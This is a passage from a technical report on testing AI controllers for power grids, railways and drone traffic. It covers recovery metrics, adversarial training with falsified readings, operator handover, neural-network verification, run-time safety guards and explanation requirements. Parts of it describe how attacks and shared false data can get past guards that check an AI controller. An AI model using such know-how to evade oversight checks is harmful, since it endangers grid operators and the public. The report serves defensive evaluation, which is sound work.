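X loses 0 + 30 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 10 + 0 = 175. Its degradation time is two steps, or 10 minutes, and its recovery time is four steps, or 20 minutes. Y also loses 175, at 25 per step, but shows no sign of recovering. Testers who compared only the area would rate X and Y as equal. Z loses only 30 if the calculation stops at the blackout, which makes it look like the best of the three. If the testers count a reward of zero for the remaining five steps, Z loses 530.

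Testers also have to decide how close to normal the reward must be to count as recovery. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, X would have recovered at step 6. A single good step may be luck, so a sensible rule would be that the reward must stay within the tolerance for, say, half an hour. Testers must compare the reward with that of the undisturbed run at the same time of day. Otherwise, a controller that does nothing may appear to recover at night because consumption falls.

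In the study's state comparison, the grid under the learned agent took an average of 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to return to a state like that of the undisturbed run. That isn't necessarily dangerous, since a grid can be just as safe with a different layout. But a grid with a line needlessly open can also earn a normal reward for days and then collapse at the next outage. Testers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the grid satisfies the N-1 rule once the reward has recovered.

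### When a blackout hides a failed recovery

The learned agent did the most harm, yet the study counted the fewest degradations under it, only 0.38 per 1,000 steps. Someone who saw only this rate would think the agent hardly affected the controller.

Early blackouts probably explain much of this, because no further degradations can be recorded after a blackout ends an episode. If the average survival was below 30 per cent, at most 10 of the 35 episodes can have run to the end, so at least 25 ended in a blackout. The average episode lasted fewer than 2,420 steps. If the rate counts only steps that the grid survived, 0.38 per 1,000 amounts to fewer than one degradation per episode, and at most 32 across all 35. Almost every degradation on the list could then have been the one that ended its episode.

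Recovery times suffer from the same problem. A degradation that ends in a blackout has no recovery time, so an average over completed recoveries leaves out the worst cases. Statisticians who study survival in medicine know this as a competing risk, since one event prevents another from ever happening. Consider two hypothetical controllers with 20 degradations each:

| | Controller P | Controller Q |
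|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 5 | 19 |
| Blackout before recovery | 15 | 1 |
| Average time of completed recoveries | 10 steps | 40 steps |

P has the better average because it recovers only from the easy cases. An evaluator should therefore ask for the number of steps survived beside every recovery figure, and for the share

degradations that end in recovery within k steps / all degradations.

The company sets k from its own needs, such as the time before the evening peak. With any k of at least 10, P can reach at most 25 per cent, however fast its successful recoveries are. Degradations that begin fewer than k steps before the end of an episode need to be counted separately, because nobody knows how they would have ended.

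Survival also changes the meaning of a figure in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, who tested learned controllers on a 14-bus grid with an opponent that disconnects lines. No controller completed a single validation episode, and they survived only 4.6 to 5.0 per cent of the steps. Lines were overloaded in 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of steps. If that is a share of all scheduled steps, lines were overloaded in about one in seven of the steps before the blackout. Some controllers also had a simple recovery rule, which returns the grid to its original layout once the lines are lightly loaded. Survival was in the same range with and without the rule.

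Li and colleagues use a different design that avoids part of the problem. They measure robustness while the disturbance continues. For resilience, they start an episode in a state that a disturbance has already produced, remove the disturbance, and calculate the expected sum of discounted rewards from there. Every disturbed state then counts, whether or not the controller recovers from it. The design also separates robustness from resilience, which the INESC TEC curves mix because the perturbation agent may still be interfering while the controller tries to recover. Li and colleagues found that some controllers recovered well from unusual states but failed when small errors persisted, while others coped with constant errors but couldn't recover from a state they had rarely met in training.

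The result depends on which disturbed states the tester chooses. If each controller starts from states its own mistakes produced, a cautious controller starts from easier states than a reckless one. To compare recovery fairly, testers can save a common set of states, such as a grid with one substation split and one line open, and start both controllers and the present method from each. They still need the full disturbed runs to measure how often a controller gets into such states.

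### Training controllers against an attacker

Developers can use perturbation agents for training as well as testing. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, did this early on with controllers that had won grid competitions. Their attacker learned which lines to disconnect, and the controller saw the true state of the grid afterwards. The attacker could attack once every 50 steps and choose from about a sixth of the lines. They trained one winning controller further against different attackers on a 36-substation grid, then measured how many of 864 steps (three days) it survived.

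| Attacks during further training | No attack in test | Random attack | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker raised survival in every column and removed the blackouts that occurred without attacks. Training against random attacks improved survival against random attacks, but survival against the learned attacker fell from 46 steps to 24. That fall may be partly due to chance, since there were only three trained models per row and ten test scenarios, but it does not support the idea that practice with random faults prepares a controller for a deliberate attack.

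The hardened controller faced the same learned attacker in training and in the test. A real attacker could study it and look for new weaknesses, so the figure of 333 steps is probably too favourable. Pan and colleagues left training the attacker and controller in turn for later work. An evaluator should require a test with a new attacker trained against the final controller.

Keeping the software secret would not have protected the controllers. An attacker trained on one competition winner cut another controller's survival from 451 steps to 98 without any access to that second controller. Pan and colleagues also concluded that the controller with the better undisturbed score was the more fragile of the two, but this depends on the measure. When both faced an attacker trained on a third controller, the one with the better undisturbed score had the lower reward (−23.1 against −6.8) but survived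 slightly longer (444 steps against 409).

Later work takes up the idea of training both sides. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeatedly pit a controller against an opponent to find dangerous combinations of outages. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that controllers trained with an opponent earned less reward during training but varied less across five training runs, and takes this as a sign of more robust policies. That inference is weak because runs also resemble each other when they all fail early, as happened with the controllers in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues.

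*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) studies voltage control under falsified readings. The controller sets batteries, inverters and other equipment on a 123-bus distribution grid once an hour, and the attacks alter its voltage readings by up to 10 per cent of the nominal value. The permitted range is only 5 per cent either side of nominal, so an attack can make a normal voltage look like a serious violation. A 10 per cent change in a line's power-flow reading would often be much less alarming. Testers therefore need to justify the limit on alterations separately for each kind of measurement.

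They compared an attack that calculates its alterations in one step with one that refines them over 20 steps. On a controller without special training, the two measures ranked the attacks in opposite order:

| Attack on the ordinary controller | Average reward | Voltage violations in 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 650 |
| One step | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Refined | −19.96 | 5,437 |

The reward combines voltage errors with power losses and the cost of operating equipment. Judged by reward alone, the one-step attack looks more harmful, but the refined attack caused 81 per cent more violations. The size of the alterations did not indicate the harm either, because the refined attack pushed only 44 per cent of readings to the permitted limit, compared with 92 per cent for the one-step attack.

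Chung and Zhang then trained one controller against each attack. The controller trained on the refined attack, the stronger of the two, had no violations under either. The one trained on the one-step attack had none under that attack but 257 under the refined one. Training on the refined attack didn't consistently increase equipment wear. Under the one-step attack, the controller trained this way made more switching operations per hour than the other one (8.7 against 7.6), but under the refined attack it made fewer (6.2 against 7.2). All 50 test episodes came from three load profiles, and the test attacks had the same settings as those in training, so the lack of violations doesn't show how the controller would cope with a larger or different attack.

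Companies can also improve the data before the controller uses them. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) left five trained controllers unchanged and gave them estimates of the grid's state of differing quality. Data assimilation produces such estimates by correcting a model's forecast with incoming measurements. Under unusually variable loads, with ten scenarios for each controller, the results were:

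| Information for the controller | Runs that reached 3,000 steps | Average reward | Survived steps with a line warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward estimate | 45 of 50 | 2,473 | 3.8% |
| With data assimilation | 48 of 50 | 2,751 | 3.2% |
| True state | 49 of 50 | 2,809 | 2.6% |

Better estimates recovered about 83 per cent of the reward that the controllers lost by not knowing the true state. The difference in survival was only three runs and could be chance. Under ordinary loads, nearly all runs survived regardless of what information the controller had, so any benefit showed only in the reward and the warnings. The errors in these runs came from uncertain loads. An attacker who knows how the estimation works could craft readings that it accepts, so a test with hostile inputs would have to include the estimation program as well as the controller.

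### Evidence from air traffic and railways

The most relevant recent experiment in air traffic concerns small delivery drones. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses the BlueSky simulator to test a policy that keeps drones apart by changing their speed. The drones fly on two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone broadcasts its own GPS position, so a fault can corrupt a drone's data about itself and its neighbours at the same time. Every second, with probability R, a simulated adversary shifts the positions by up to 60 metres in each direction and alters speeds and headings.

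A policy trained on true positions had almost no near-collisions, which the study defines as distances below 100 metres, until R reached about 0.25. The count then rose steeply, to about 18 per episode at R = 0.95. With a policy trained with the adversary, the count stayed near zero until R reached about 0.35 and rose to about 5 at R = 0.95. Even this policy faces a hard limit, because if the errors of two drones point in opposite directions, the apparent distance between them can be wrong by 120 metres along one axis, which is more than the distance the policy is meant to keep.

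Zongo and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that their adversary makes a new decision each second, while a real attacker who falsifies satellite signals usually moves the reported position slowly and steadily in one direction. At R = 0.35, the chance that ten particular seconds in a row are all corrupted is 0.35¹⁰, or about 1 in 36,000, whereas a persistent attacker would corrupt all ten. They expect the advantage of their training to shrink as attacks become more persistent. The test also omits delayed and lost messages, and the comparison doesn't include any other robust training method.

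The result doesn't carry over directly to an air traffic control centre, where radar can check the position an aircraft reports. A test for such a centre should make the two sources disagree and record which one the AI system follows. It should also continue after the false signal stops, to measure how long traffic takes to return to normal. The drone study counts near-collisions and measures smallest distances, but it doesn't measure recovery time.

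There is less evidence for railways. Castagna and colleagues tested AI dispatchers in which each train uses information from the first other train on its projected path. They assumed flawless communication, with no failures or hostile messages. The low deadlock rate, below 5 per cent, therefore shows how the system handles broken-down trains when all its information is correct. According to CORDIS, the AI4REALNET project has built perturbation agents for railways, air traffic and grids.

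A railway test could start with messages that arrive late, go missing or place a train on the wrong track. Deadlock is a useful measure here because a deadlocked train, as Castagna and colleagues define it, can't move for the rest of the episode. Like a blackout in the grid tests, deadlock makes recovery impossible. The main score of the 2026 railway competition could obscure deadlocks because the Flatland Association's rules cap each train's penalty at the length of the episode. In a run with 80 trains, one that never moves again lowers the score by at most 1.25 points out of 100. Testers should report the number of deadlocked trains separately, along with how long the total delay takes to return to that of the undisturbed run.

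### Handing control back to operators

A network can recover even if its AI controller doesn't, provided that operators notice the problem and take over in time. The recovery time that matters to the company is

detection + handover + diagnosis + repair.

In a hypothetical case, false readings begin at 14:00, and ten minutes later the controller opens a line that should have stayed closed.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous stage |
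|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | An alarm warns the operator | 20 (detection) |
| 14:23 | The operator has control | 3 (handover) |
| 14:33 | Independent measurements confirm the true state | 10 (diagnosis) |
| 14:50 | The grid satisfies the N-1 rule again | 17 (repair) |

The control room took 50 minutes to recover, and the handover itself took only three of them. A supplier that advertises a three-minute handover is therefore describing only the smallest part of the recovery. If the controller went back into service at 17:00, it would also have been unavailable for more than two and a half hours, which the company needs to know to plan its staffing.

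Detection is the least certain stage. AI4REALNET (2026) places an alarm function beside the agents in its grid assistant, but an alarm that reads the same false data as the controller may fail to go off. Testers should alter the inputs of both and count the disturbances in which the controller fails without a warning. They should also vary whether the operators' screens show the false data. In one set of trials, only the AI system should receive it, as in the INESC TEC study. In another, operators should see the same false values and have to find the error from other measurements or by telephoning a substation. A large difference in results between the two sets would show that the safeguard depends on the operators' screens being correct.

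The trials should also interrupt the controller partway through a sequence of actions. It may have completed one of three planned switching actions, leaving the grid in a layout that works only if the other two follow. The operator then needs a list of what the controller has done and what it was about to do. Handover is hardest when the grid is heavily loaded, which is also when a well-timed attack would come. Trials held only in quiet periods will make the procedure look faster and safer than it is. The trials also need many different operators, because 22 handovers by the same two people are not 22 independent runs.

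*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists methods that let software mark a safe state and return to it automatically after a fault. These methods can restore the controller's memory and settings, but they can't restore power to a district or cool an overheated line. A controller that returns to its earlier state while the readings are still false may also make the same mistake again. A test should therefore keep feeding the controller false data after it returns to the safe state, and check whether it repeats the mistake.

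The company also needs a written rule for returning the controller to service. The reward may look normal by 14:50 only because the operator has repaired the damage, so a normal reward does not show that the controller is fit to continue. Before the controller resumes, someone should confirm that the false data have stopped and clear any that remain in its memory. Engineers can then give it the current state of the grid and compare its proposed actions with what the operator is doing.

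## Proving limits on behaviour and checking actions before they take effect

A controller that withstands every false reading in a test such as INESC TEC's may still fail on one that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can rule this out for a whole region of inputs, for example every set of readings within 2 per cent of the current ones. Researchers have produced such proofs for neural networks used on grids, but the proofs mostly cover single decisions under fixed assumptions. A company can also use a run-time guard, which checks each action before it takes effect.

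### Certificates and Lipschitz bounds

For the stability property in ISO/IEC 24029-2, the evaluator chooses the size of disturbance. A local robustness certificate instead gives the size that a particular input x can tolerate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define it as a number c such that the output stays the same for every change δ to x with ‖δ‖ < c.

One way to find c uses the Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast a function g can change:

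‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

Suppose a controller either splits a substation or does nothing, and g is the score for splitting minus the score for doing nothing. At the current readings g is 6, and it can change by at most K = 0.5 for each megawatt of change in the readings. Reversing the decision therefore requires a change of at least 6 / 0.5 = 12 megawatts, so c is 12 megawatts. If an attack program finds a change of 15 megawatts that reverses the decision, the smallest change that does so is between 12 and 15 megawatts.

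The result depends on how ‖δ‖ measures size. With the usual Euclidean length, errors of 2 megawatts at each of 100 meters give ‖δ‖ = √(100 × 2²) = 20 megawatts, which the certificate does not cover.

Multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives a simple upper limit for K. If each of five layers can at most double a difference, the limit is 32, and the certificate in the example shrinks to 6/32, or about 0.2 megawatts. The true constant may be much smaller, but it can't be found with this calculation. Developers can avoid the problem by training Lipschitz networks, which keep K low by design. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using certificates during operation as well, so that a low value triggers a fallback, a slower formal check or a human decision.

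### Bound propagation and mixed-integer verification

Other methods calculate the range of outputs for a whole region of inputs. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, which never exceeds 1.

Bound propagation carries ranges from layer to layer. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range of the sum is 0 to 2. This bound is valid but loose, because the two neurons can't both reach 1 for the same x. If the company requires an output below 1.5, the method can't decide the question. Sloping lines give a tighter bound here:

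max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, so the sum is at most 1.

CROWN, a widely used method, works with such lines. In larger networks the lines also leave gaps, so a verifier splits the region into smaller cases and bounds each separately. It continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Mixed-integer verification gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether its output is above zero. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is linear, and an optimiser can find the largest violation exactly. With 225 neurons, the variables have up to 2²²⁵ combinations of values, or more than 10⁶⁷. The solver rules out most of them in groups, but large networks still take too long to verify. *Closing the Loop* (2022) calls this kind of search complete because it covers the entire input region.

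Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced neural network verification to power systems. Their networks classified a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe, including under the N-1 rule, on grids of up to 162 buses. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, extended verification to networks that choose the cheapest generation within a grid's limits. The proven worst-case violations of those limits were up to ten times larger than the violations found by conventional methods. They occurred at the edges of the training region, and training on a larger region than the verified one reduced them. A company should therefore have its networks trained on conditions somewhat beyond the operating envelope.

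### What verifiers could do by 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the winning program:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases solved | Time allowed for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 | 11.5 hours |
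| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 6 hours |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 6 hours |
| Image classifiers chosen to include hard cases | Not stated | 38 of 60 | 6 hours |

A case counts as solved if the program proves the property or finds a counterexample. For power flow, it proved the property in 62 cases and found a counterexample in six, mostly in about two seconds and never in more than 308 seconds. VGG-16 was the largest network, but some of its cases changed only a single pixel, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The disturbances and permitted violations in the power-flow cases were also adjusted so that a simple attack would not easily find a counterexample. The 68 solved cases therefore show what verifiers can handle, and a grid company would still have to prove its own limits.

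Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the neural network rounds its results. An evaluator should repeat important proofs with a second verifier and run every counterexample on the software that the control room will use.

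Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, show how far a proof can be from a test result. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 to 250 neurons to estimate every voltage on a grid. They then compared the largest violation of the voltage limits in 5,000 test cases with an upper bound that a verifier proved for all loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. A second version of each network had a training penalty for high worst-case bounds. The figures are percentages of nominal voltage:

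| Grid | Ordinary training, test | Ordinary training, proved bound | With penalty, test | With penalty, proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0 | 344 | 0 | 13 |
| 118 buses | 3 | 132 | 2 | 38 |
| 300 buses | 13 | 273 | 8 | 37 |
| 793 buses | 1 | 5,300 | 5 | 35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. A bound of 5,300 per cent probably reflects the verifier more than the network, because time limits of 100 to 300 seconds cut the search short. The bounds also remained substantial when Giraud and colleagues shrank the range of loads to almost nothing. The penalty made the bounds far more useful but increased training time by 42 per cent on the largest grid. Even so, a possible violation of 35 per cent is too large for a control room to accept. An evaluator should ask for the test result, the bound and the verifier's time limit.

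### What a certificate leaves out

Like any proof of stability, a certificate can guarantee a wrong decision. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 97, and the controller does nothing. Its certificate guarantees the same decision for any change in flow of up to 12 megawatts. If the flow really rises to 104, the controller should act, but the certificate guarantees that it won't. Before anyone starts a proof, an engineer who knows the network should check that the property to be proved is the one the company wants.

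Most certificates also cover only one decision, while a controller that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week. Each action changes the state the controller faces next, so a proof about a sequence of decisions has to include the physics of the grid. The 2026 competition included two sets of such cases, one of 12 and one of 80. The two leading programs solved all of them, but the controlled systems had only two to six state variables. Giraud and colleagues leave limits on how fast generators can change their output to future work. *Closing the Loop* found the dynamic model of a planned North Sea wind hub too complex for global guarantees.

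A proof also applies only within the region it covers. If a load reached 105 per cent of nominal, none of the bounds for Giraud and colleagues' networks would apply. Their proofs for voltage networks also assume fixed connections between lines, so they no longer apply after an outage or a topology action. For a controller that switches substations, the company would need a proof for every layout it allows, and new proofs after retraining.

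### How a run-time guard works

A guard has an easier task than a verifier, because it needs to judge only one action in the current state. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes a typical sequence:

1. The AI controller proposes an action.
2. The guard simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
3. It checks whether any line would exceed its limit.
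4. If no line would, the action takes effect. Otherwise, the guard searches a short list of alternatives for a safe action that changes as little of the proposal as possible.

The design also needs a rule for when none of the alternatives is safe. If a grid is already overloaded, refusing every action leaves it overloaded, so the guard may have to choose the least harmful action and alert the operator.

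A one-step check can also accept an action that leaves no safe action ten minutes later, or one that breaks the N-1 rule. The guard would need 186 more power-flow calculations per proposal to check that rule on the 118-bus grid of the 2026 challenge.

### Testing the guard

Testers measure a guard by two rates:

miss rate = unsafe actions accepted / all unsafe actions proposed,

needless refusal rate = safe actions refused / all safe actions proposed.

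To find out which actions were unsafe, testers run every proposed action on a copy of the simulated grid, as Subrahmanyam and Choudhary did with the rejected actions in FLARE. They need to run the accepted actions in a more detailed simulator than the one the guard uses to accept or reject them, because a test with the same equations and data won't reveal unsafe actions that the guard accepted.

Delay matters most when the guard refuses an action, because it has to search for an alternative only in that case. Testers should therefore report the slowest responses on heavily loaded days and count a safe action as a failure if it arrives after the decision deadline.

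A guard that reads the same meters as the AI system can make the same mistake. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 96, but its meter reads 70. The AI system proposes an action that adds 10 megawatts. The guard calculates a flow of 80 and accepts the action, but the real flow rises to 106. Testers should corrupt only the AI system's data in one set of runs and both systems' data in another. If the guard misses far more unsafe actions in the second set, it needs independent measurements.

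### GridAnchor

GridAnchor, a guard published in November 2026, checks both an action and the information behind it. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) tested it on a simulated rural grid with three AI agents. One forecasts loads and renewable output, one estimates voltages, and a small language model controls batteries and curtails renewable generation. The guard compares the agents' outputs with meter readings and a simplified grid model. If an output looks wrong, the guard corrects the inputs and reruns the later agents. If the proposed action still looks wrong, it calculates the smallest change that should keep voltages within their limits.

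Bahi and Masrur set the false-alarm rate in advance, using data without errors. At targets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, GridAnchor flagged 1.17, 5.07 and 9.96 per cent of correct statements in steps without an injected error. But when another statement in the same step was wrong, it flagged 16.74 per cent of the correct ones at the 5 per cent target. Its flags therefore don't reliably show which number is wrong, although it usually identified the agent that caused the problem.

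They then let the agents control the simulated grid for 16 days, three times over, with about 126 injected errors each time:

| Protection | Voltages outside the limits | Renewable energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 MWh |
| Power-flow simulation of each action, with GridAnchor's corrections | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Filter that adjusts every action | 0 | 50.0 MWh |

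The percentages count every bus at every 15-minute step, so 0.0002 per cent is about one violation across all three runs. The test therefore can't distinguish GridAnchor from the simpler simulation check, but it does show that the filter curtailed about 50 per cent more energy. Sixteen days without a violation support only the claim that fewer than 17 per cent of such days would have one.

GridAnchor took about 9 milliseconds per step, which is negligible on this grid. Removing a further 20 per cent of meter readings hardly affected its detection of errors, but Bahi and Masrur did not test it with falsified readings. GridAnchor also missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with each other. It depends on the voltage estimate as well. A safety margin calculated from clean estimates covered only 33 per cent of the errors at the steps where GridAnchor changed an action, against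 a target of 95 per cent. After Bahi and Masrur nearly quadrupled the margin, it covered 95.6 per cent on the test days, but only 84 per cent while the forecasting or estimating agent was in error.

### Does a guarded model need less testing?

Malik argues that a guard makes safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution". On this view, a company could test the guard thoroughly and treat the model inside it as replaceable. The guard is usually simpler than the model, and the company would not have to prove that a large neural network never proposes a dangerous action. GridAnchor's results give this argument some support, since the unprotected agents carried out about 38 faulty actions per run and the guarded agents carried out none.

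Malik's own results count against the broader claim. On a 14-bus grid with episodes of at most 200 steps, the averages were:

| Controller | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Trained, without the guard | 164 |
| Trained, with the guard | 188 |
| Random actions, with the guard | 102 |

The guarded random controller failed sooner than the trained controller without a guard. A guard can block a harmful action, but it can't make a poor controller relieve an overload in time. It may also allow a series of actions that are harmless individually but together use up the grid's spare capacity.

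The model's quality also affects how often the guard fails:

unsafe actions carried out = unsafe proposals × miss rate.

If the guard misses 1 per cent of unsafe proposals, a model that makes one unsafe proposal a day causes an unsafe action about every 100 days. If the model is retrained and then makes ten unsafe proposals a day, it causes an unsafe action about every ten days, and possibly more often if its proposals exploit errors in the guard's simulation.

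If the guard is well tested, testers can spend less effort proving that the model never proposes an overload, but they still need to test missed alarms, long sequences and recovery. They should run the model with and without the guard and report the number of refusals, because a system that relies on constant refusals has little protection if the guard fails. After retraining the model, the company has to repeat the combined test even if the guard's software is unchanged. With GridAnchor, it also has to recalibrate the guard, because Bahi and Masrur's error rates and margins hold only for the agents, meters and grid layout used to set them.

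## Deciding what the system must be able to explain

A run-time guard can block an overload without anyone knowing why the AI system proposed the action that would have caused it. But an operator needs an explanation to decide whether to accept a recommendation, and an engineer needs one to find out why the system keeps making bad proposals. Nobody can test a requirement that only says "the system must be explainable". A company can write a testable one by choosing a specific decision, such as whether to split a substation, and working out who needs an explanation, what they will use it to decide, how long they have and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

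### Who needs the explanation

For a recommended switching action on a grid, the answers might be:

| Person | What they decide | Time available | Result of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accept the action, reject it or look for another | About three minutes | An overload, or an expensive remedy that nobody needed |
| Engineer | Whether the model has learned a faulty rule | Days or weeks | The fault affects every later recommendation |
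| Investigator | What led to an incident | Months | The incident happens again |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence supports approval | Weeks or months | An unsafe system enters service |

EASA's concept paper on machine learning in aviation similarly separates explanations for the people who use a system from explanations for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who typically need a deeper view of the design. It also distinguishes explaining a whole model from explaining one output. A ranking of the inputs that mattered most over a year is of little use to an operator making a decision about one substation, but an engineer may learn from it that the model relies more on the time of day than on the line flows.

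The cost of mistakes affects what the operator's explanation should achieve. Suppose 1 recommendation in 100 is bad. Accepting a bad one costs €500,000 on average, and rejecting a good one costs €20,000 because the operator has to pay for another remedy. Without an explanation, operators accept 90 per cent of the bad recommendations and reject 5 per cent of the good ones. With an explanation, they accept only 40 per cent of the bad ones but reject 10 per cent of the good ones, because some of the details put them off. The expected cost per recommendation is

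without: 0.01 × 0.9 × 500,000 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 20,000 = €5,490,

with: 0.01 × 0.4 × 500,000 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 20,000 = €3,980.

The explanation is worth having here, but it would do more harm than good if rejecting a good recommendation cost more than about €50,000. Only trials with operators can measure the real acceptance rates. Before those trials, a company can still run the calculation with guessed rates to see which of the two errors is more important for the explanation to prevent.

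### A switching recommendation within five minutes

Suppose an AI assistant receives new data every five minutes and the operator has to act before the next data arrive. The assistant needs 20 seconds to compute, the switching takes 60 seconds, and the company keeps 40 in reserve. That leaves

300 − 20 − 60 − 40 = 180 seconds.

If an operator has three minutes to act, and needs 90 seconds for their own power-flow check and 45 seconds to decide, 45 seconds are left for reading the system's explanation. At 200 words a minute, the explanation can be at most 150 words long, and it must be shorter if alarms are sounding.

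At 14:00, line A carries 92 megawatts and has a limit of 100. The forecast for 14:10 is 106. The assistant recommends splitting the busbars at a nearby substation and displays four pieces of information:

- **Predicted loadings.** At 14:10, the split lowers the flow on line A from 106 to 84 megawatts and raises the flow on line B from 70 to 88. Line B also has a limit of 100, and would carry 97 after the worst single outage.
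- **Rejected alternative.** Opening line C would lower the flow on line A to 80, but a single outage could then push line B to 112.
- **Confidence.** There is a 93 per cent chance that the grid will satisfy the N-1 rule after the split.
- **Condition that would change the advice.** If line B would carry more than 73 megawatts without the split, the assistant recommends reducing the output of a wind farm instead.

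The last two items follow from the first. The split adds 18 megawatts to line B and the worst outage adds another 9, so line B reaches its limit if its flow starts at 73 megawatts. If forecast errors for line B are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, its flow has about a 7 per cent chance of exceeding the forecast by more than 3 megawatts.

The condition is probably the most useful item for an experienced operator, who may have information the assistant lacks. For example, an operator who knows that a factory supplied through line B is about to restart, adding 5 megawatts to the line's flow, can reject the split immediately.

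If the figure of 73 megawatts is right about the grid, the split breaks the N-1 rule above that flow, which a power-flow calculation can confirm. If it is also right about the model, the model stops recommending the split at that point. But a trained policy might go on recommending the split up to 76 megawatts. The explanation would then be correct about the grid but not faithful to the model, meaning that it would not match how the model actually reaches its output. Testers who find such a gap have also found a fault in the assistant, which gives bad advice when the flow is between 73 and 76 megawatts.

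### Requirements that testers can check

The company can now write down what the assistant has to achieve. The thresholds here are hypothetical.

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Every recommendation comes with all four items | Check every log automatically |
| Accuracy about the grid | Predicted loadings are within 1% of each line's limit in 95% of cases | Compare them with a more detailed simulation |
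| Faithfulness to the model | The advice changes within 1 MW of the stated condition in 95% of cases | Run the model just below and just above the condition |
| Delay | All four items appear within 20 seconds in 99% of cases | Measure on heavily loaded days |
| Uncertainty | The stated confidence matches the share of successes | Group recommendations by confidence and count |
| Records | Engineers can reproduce any recommendation and its explanation | Replay a random sample |

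Testers need 59 independent recommendations without a mismatch to show with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant meets the faithfulness requirement. They can change the reading for line B by raising the consumption behind it in the simulator and letting all the flows adjust. This is better than overwriting the reading, because a grid in which only that number changes may be physically impossible.

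Suppose the assistant gives 400 recommendations with a stated confidence of 93 per cent. The standard error of the measured success rate is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400), or 1.3 percentage points, so a result between about 90.5 and 95.5 per cent is consistent with the claim. But an assistant that always displays 93 per cent would also pass this test if its average success rate were 93 per cent. Testers should also measure the success rate separately for calm and heavily loaded hours. If the assistant succeeds 99 per cent of the time in calm hours and 87 per cent in loaded ones, a constant figure of 93 per cent misleads operators in the loaded hours, when they depend on it.

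The concept paper is most specific about records. EASA expects recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself, and to continue while the system operates. After an accident, investigators must be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and see when communication between the system and its user broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. A grid company should store readings as the assistant received them, because later corrections would hide a false value. It also needs to keep the model version, the explanation as it appeared on screen, and the operator's response.

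Replaying a decision works only if the system is deterministic. In their concept note for NIST, Sheh and Stanley give the example of a deterministic diagnostic assistant with "traceable, auditable rationales". A language model may give different reasons when an investigator repeats the question later, so the company has to keep the text of its original answer.

### Why trains and aircraft need different explanations

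A railway dispatcher usually has longer to decide than a grid operator, and a wrong decision mostly causes delay, but the effects spread further. If an assistant recommends holding a freight train at a junction for six minutes, the dispatcher needs to see which trains will lose time over the next hour, and where. The explanation might give a total delay of 38 minutes if the freight train is held and 61 minutes if it goes first. The main uncertainty is how long the disruption will last, and the advice often depends on this too. For example, it might change if a broken-down train ahead will move within ten minutes, which the dispatcher can check against the repair crew's telephone reports.

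An air traffic controller may have only seconds to assess an AI assistant's advice. If two aircraft are flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, the distance between them shrinks by four nautical miles while the controller spends 15 seconds reading. The assistant should therefore explain its advice on the radar display, by drawing the two projected paths and showing the smallest distance between the aircraft, for instance three nautical miles if nobody acts and seven if one of them turns. If it rejected a climb because a third aircraft was in the way, it can mark that aircraft.

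EASA's concept paper says that users gain nothing from a real-time explanation when a situation is time-critical, and can read it afterwards. But it also calls for information before any action that affects the operation, above all short-term, tactical actions. A reasonable way to reconcile the two is to show the consequences first and give the reasons later. Users can also rely on what they learned in training about how the system works, which the paper calls latent explainability. The training material is therefore part of the explanation, and testers should check it against the current version of the model.

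### What the rules require

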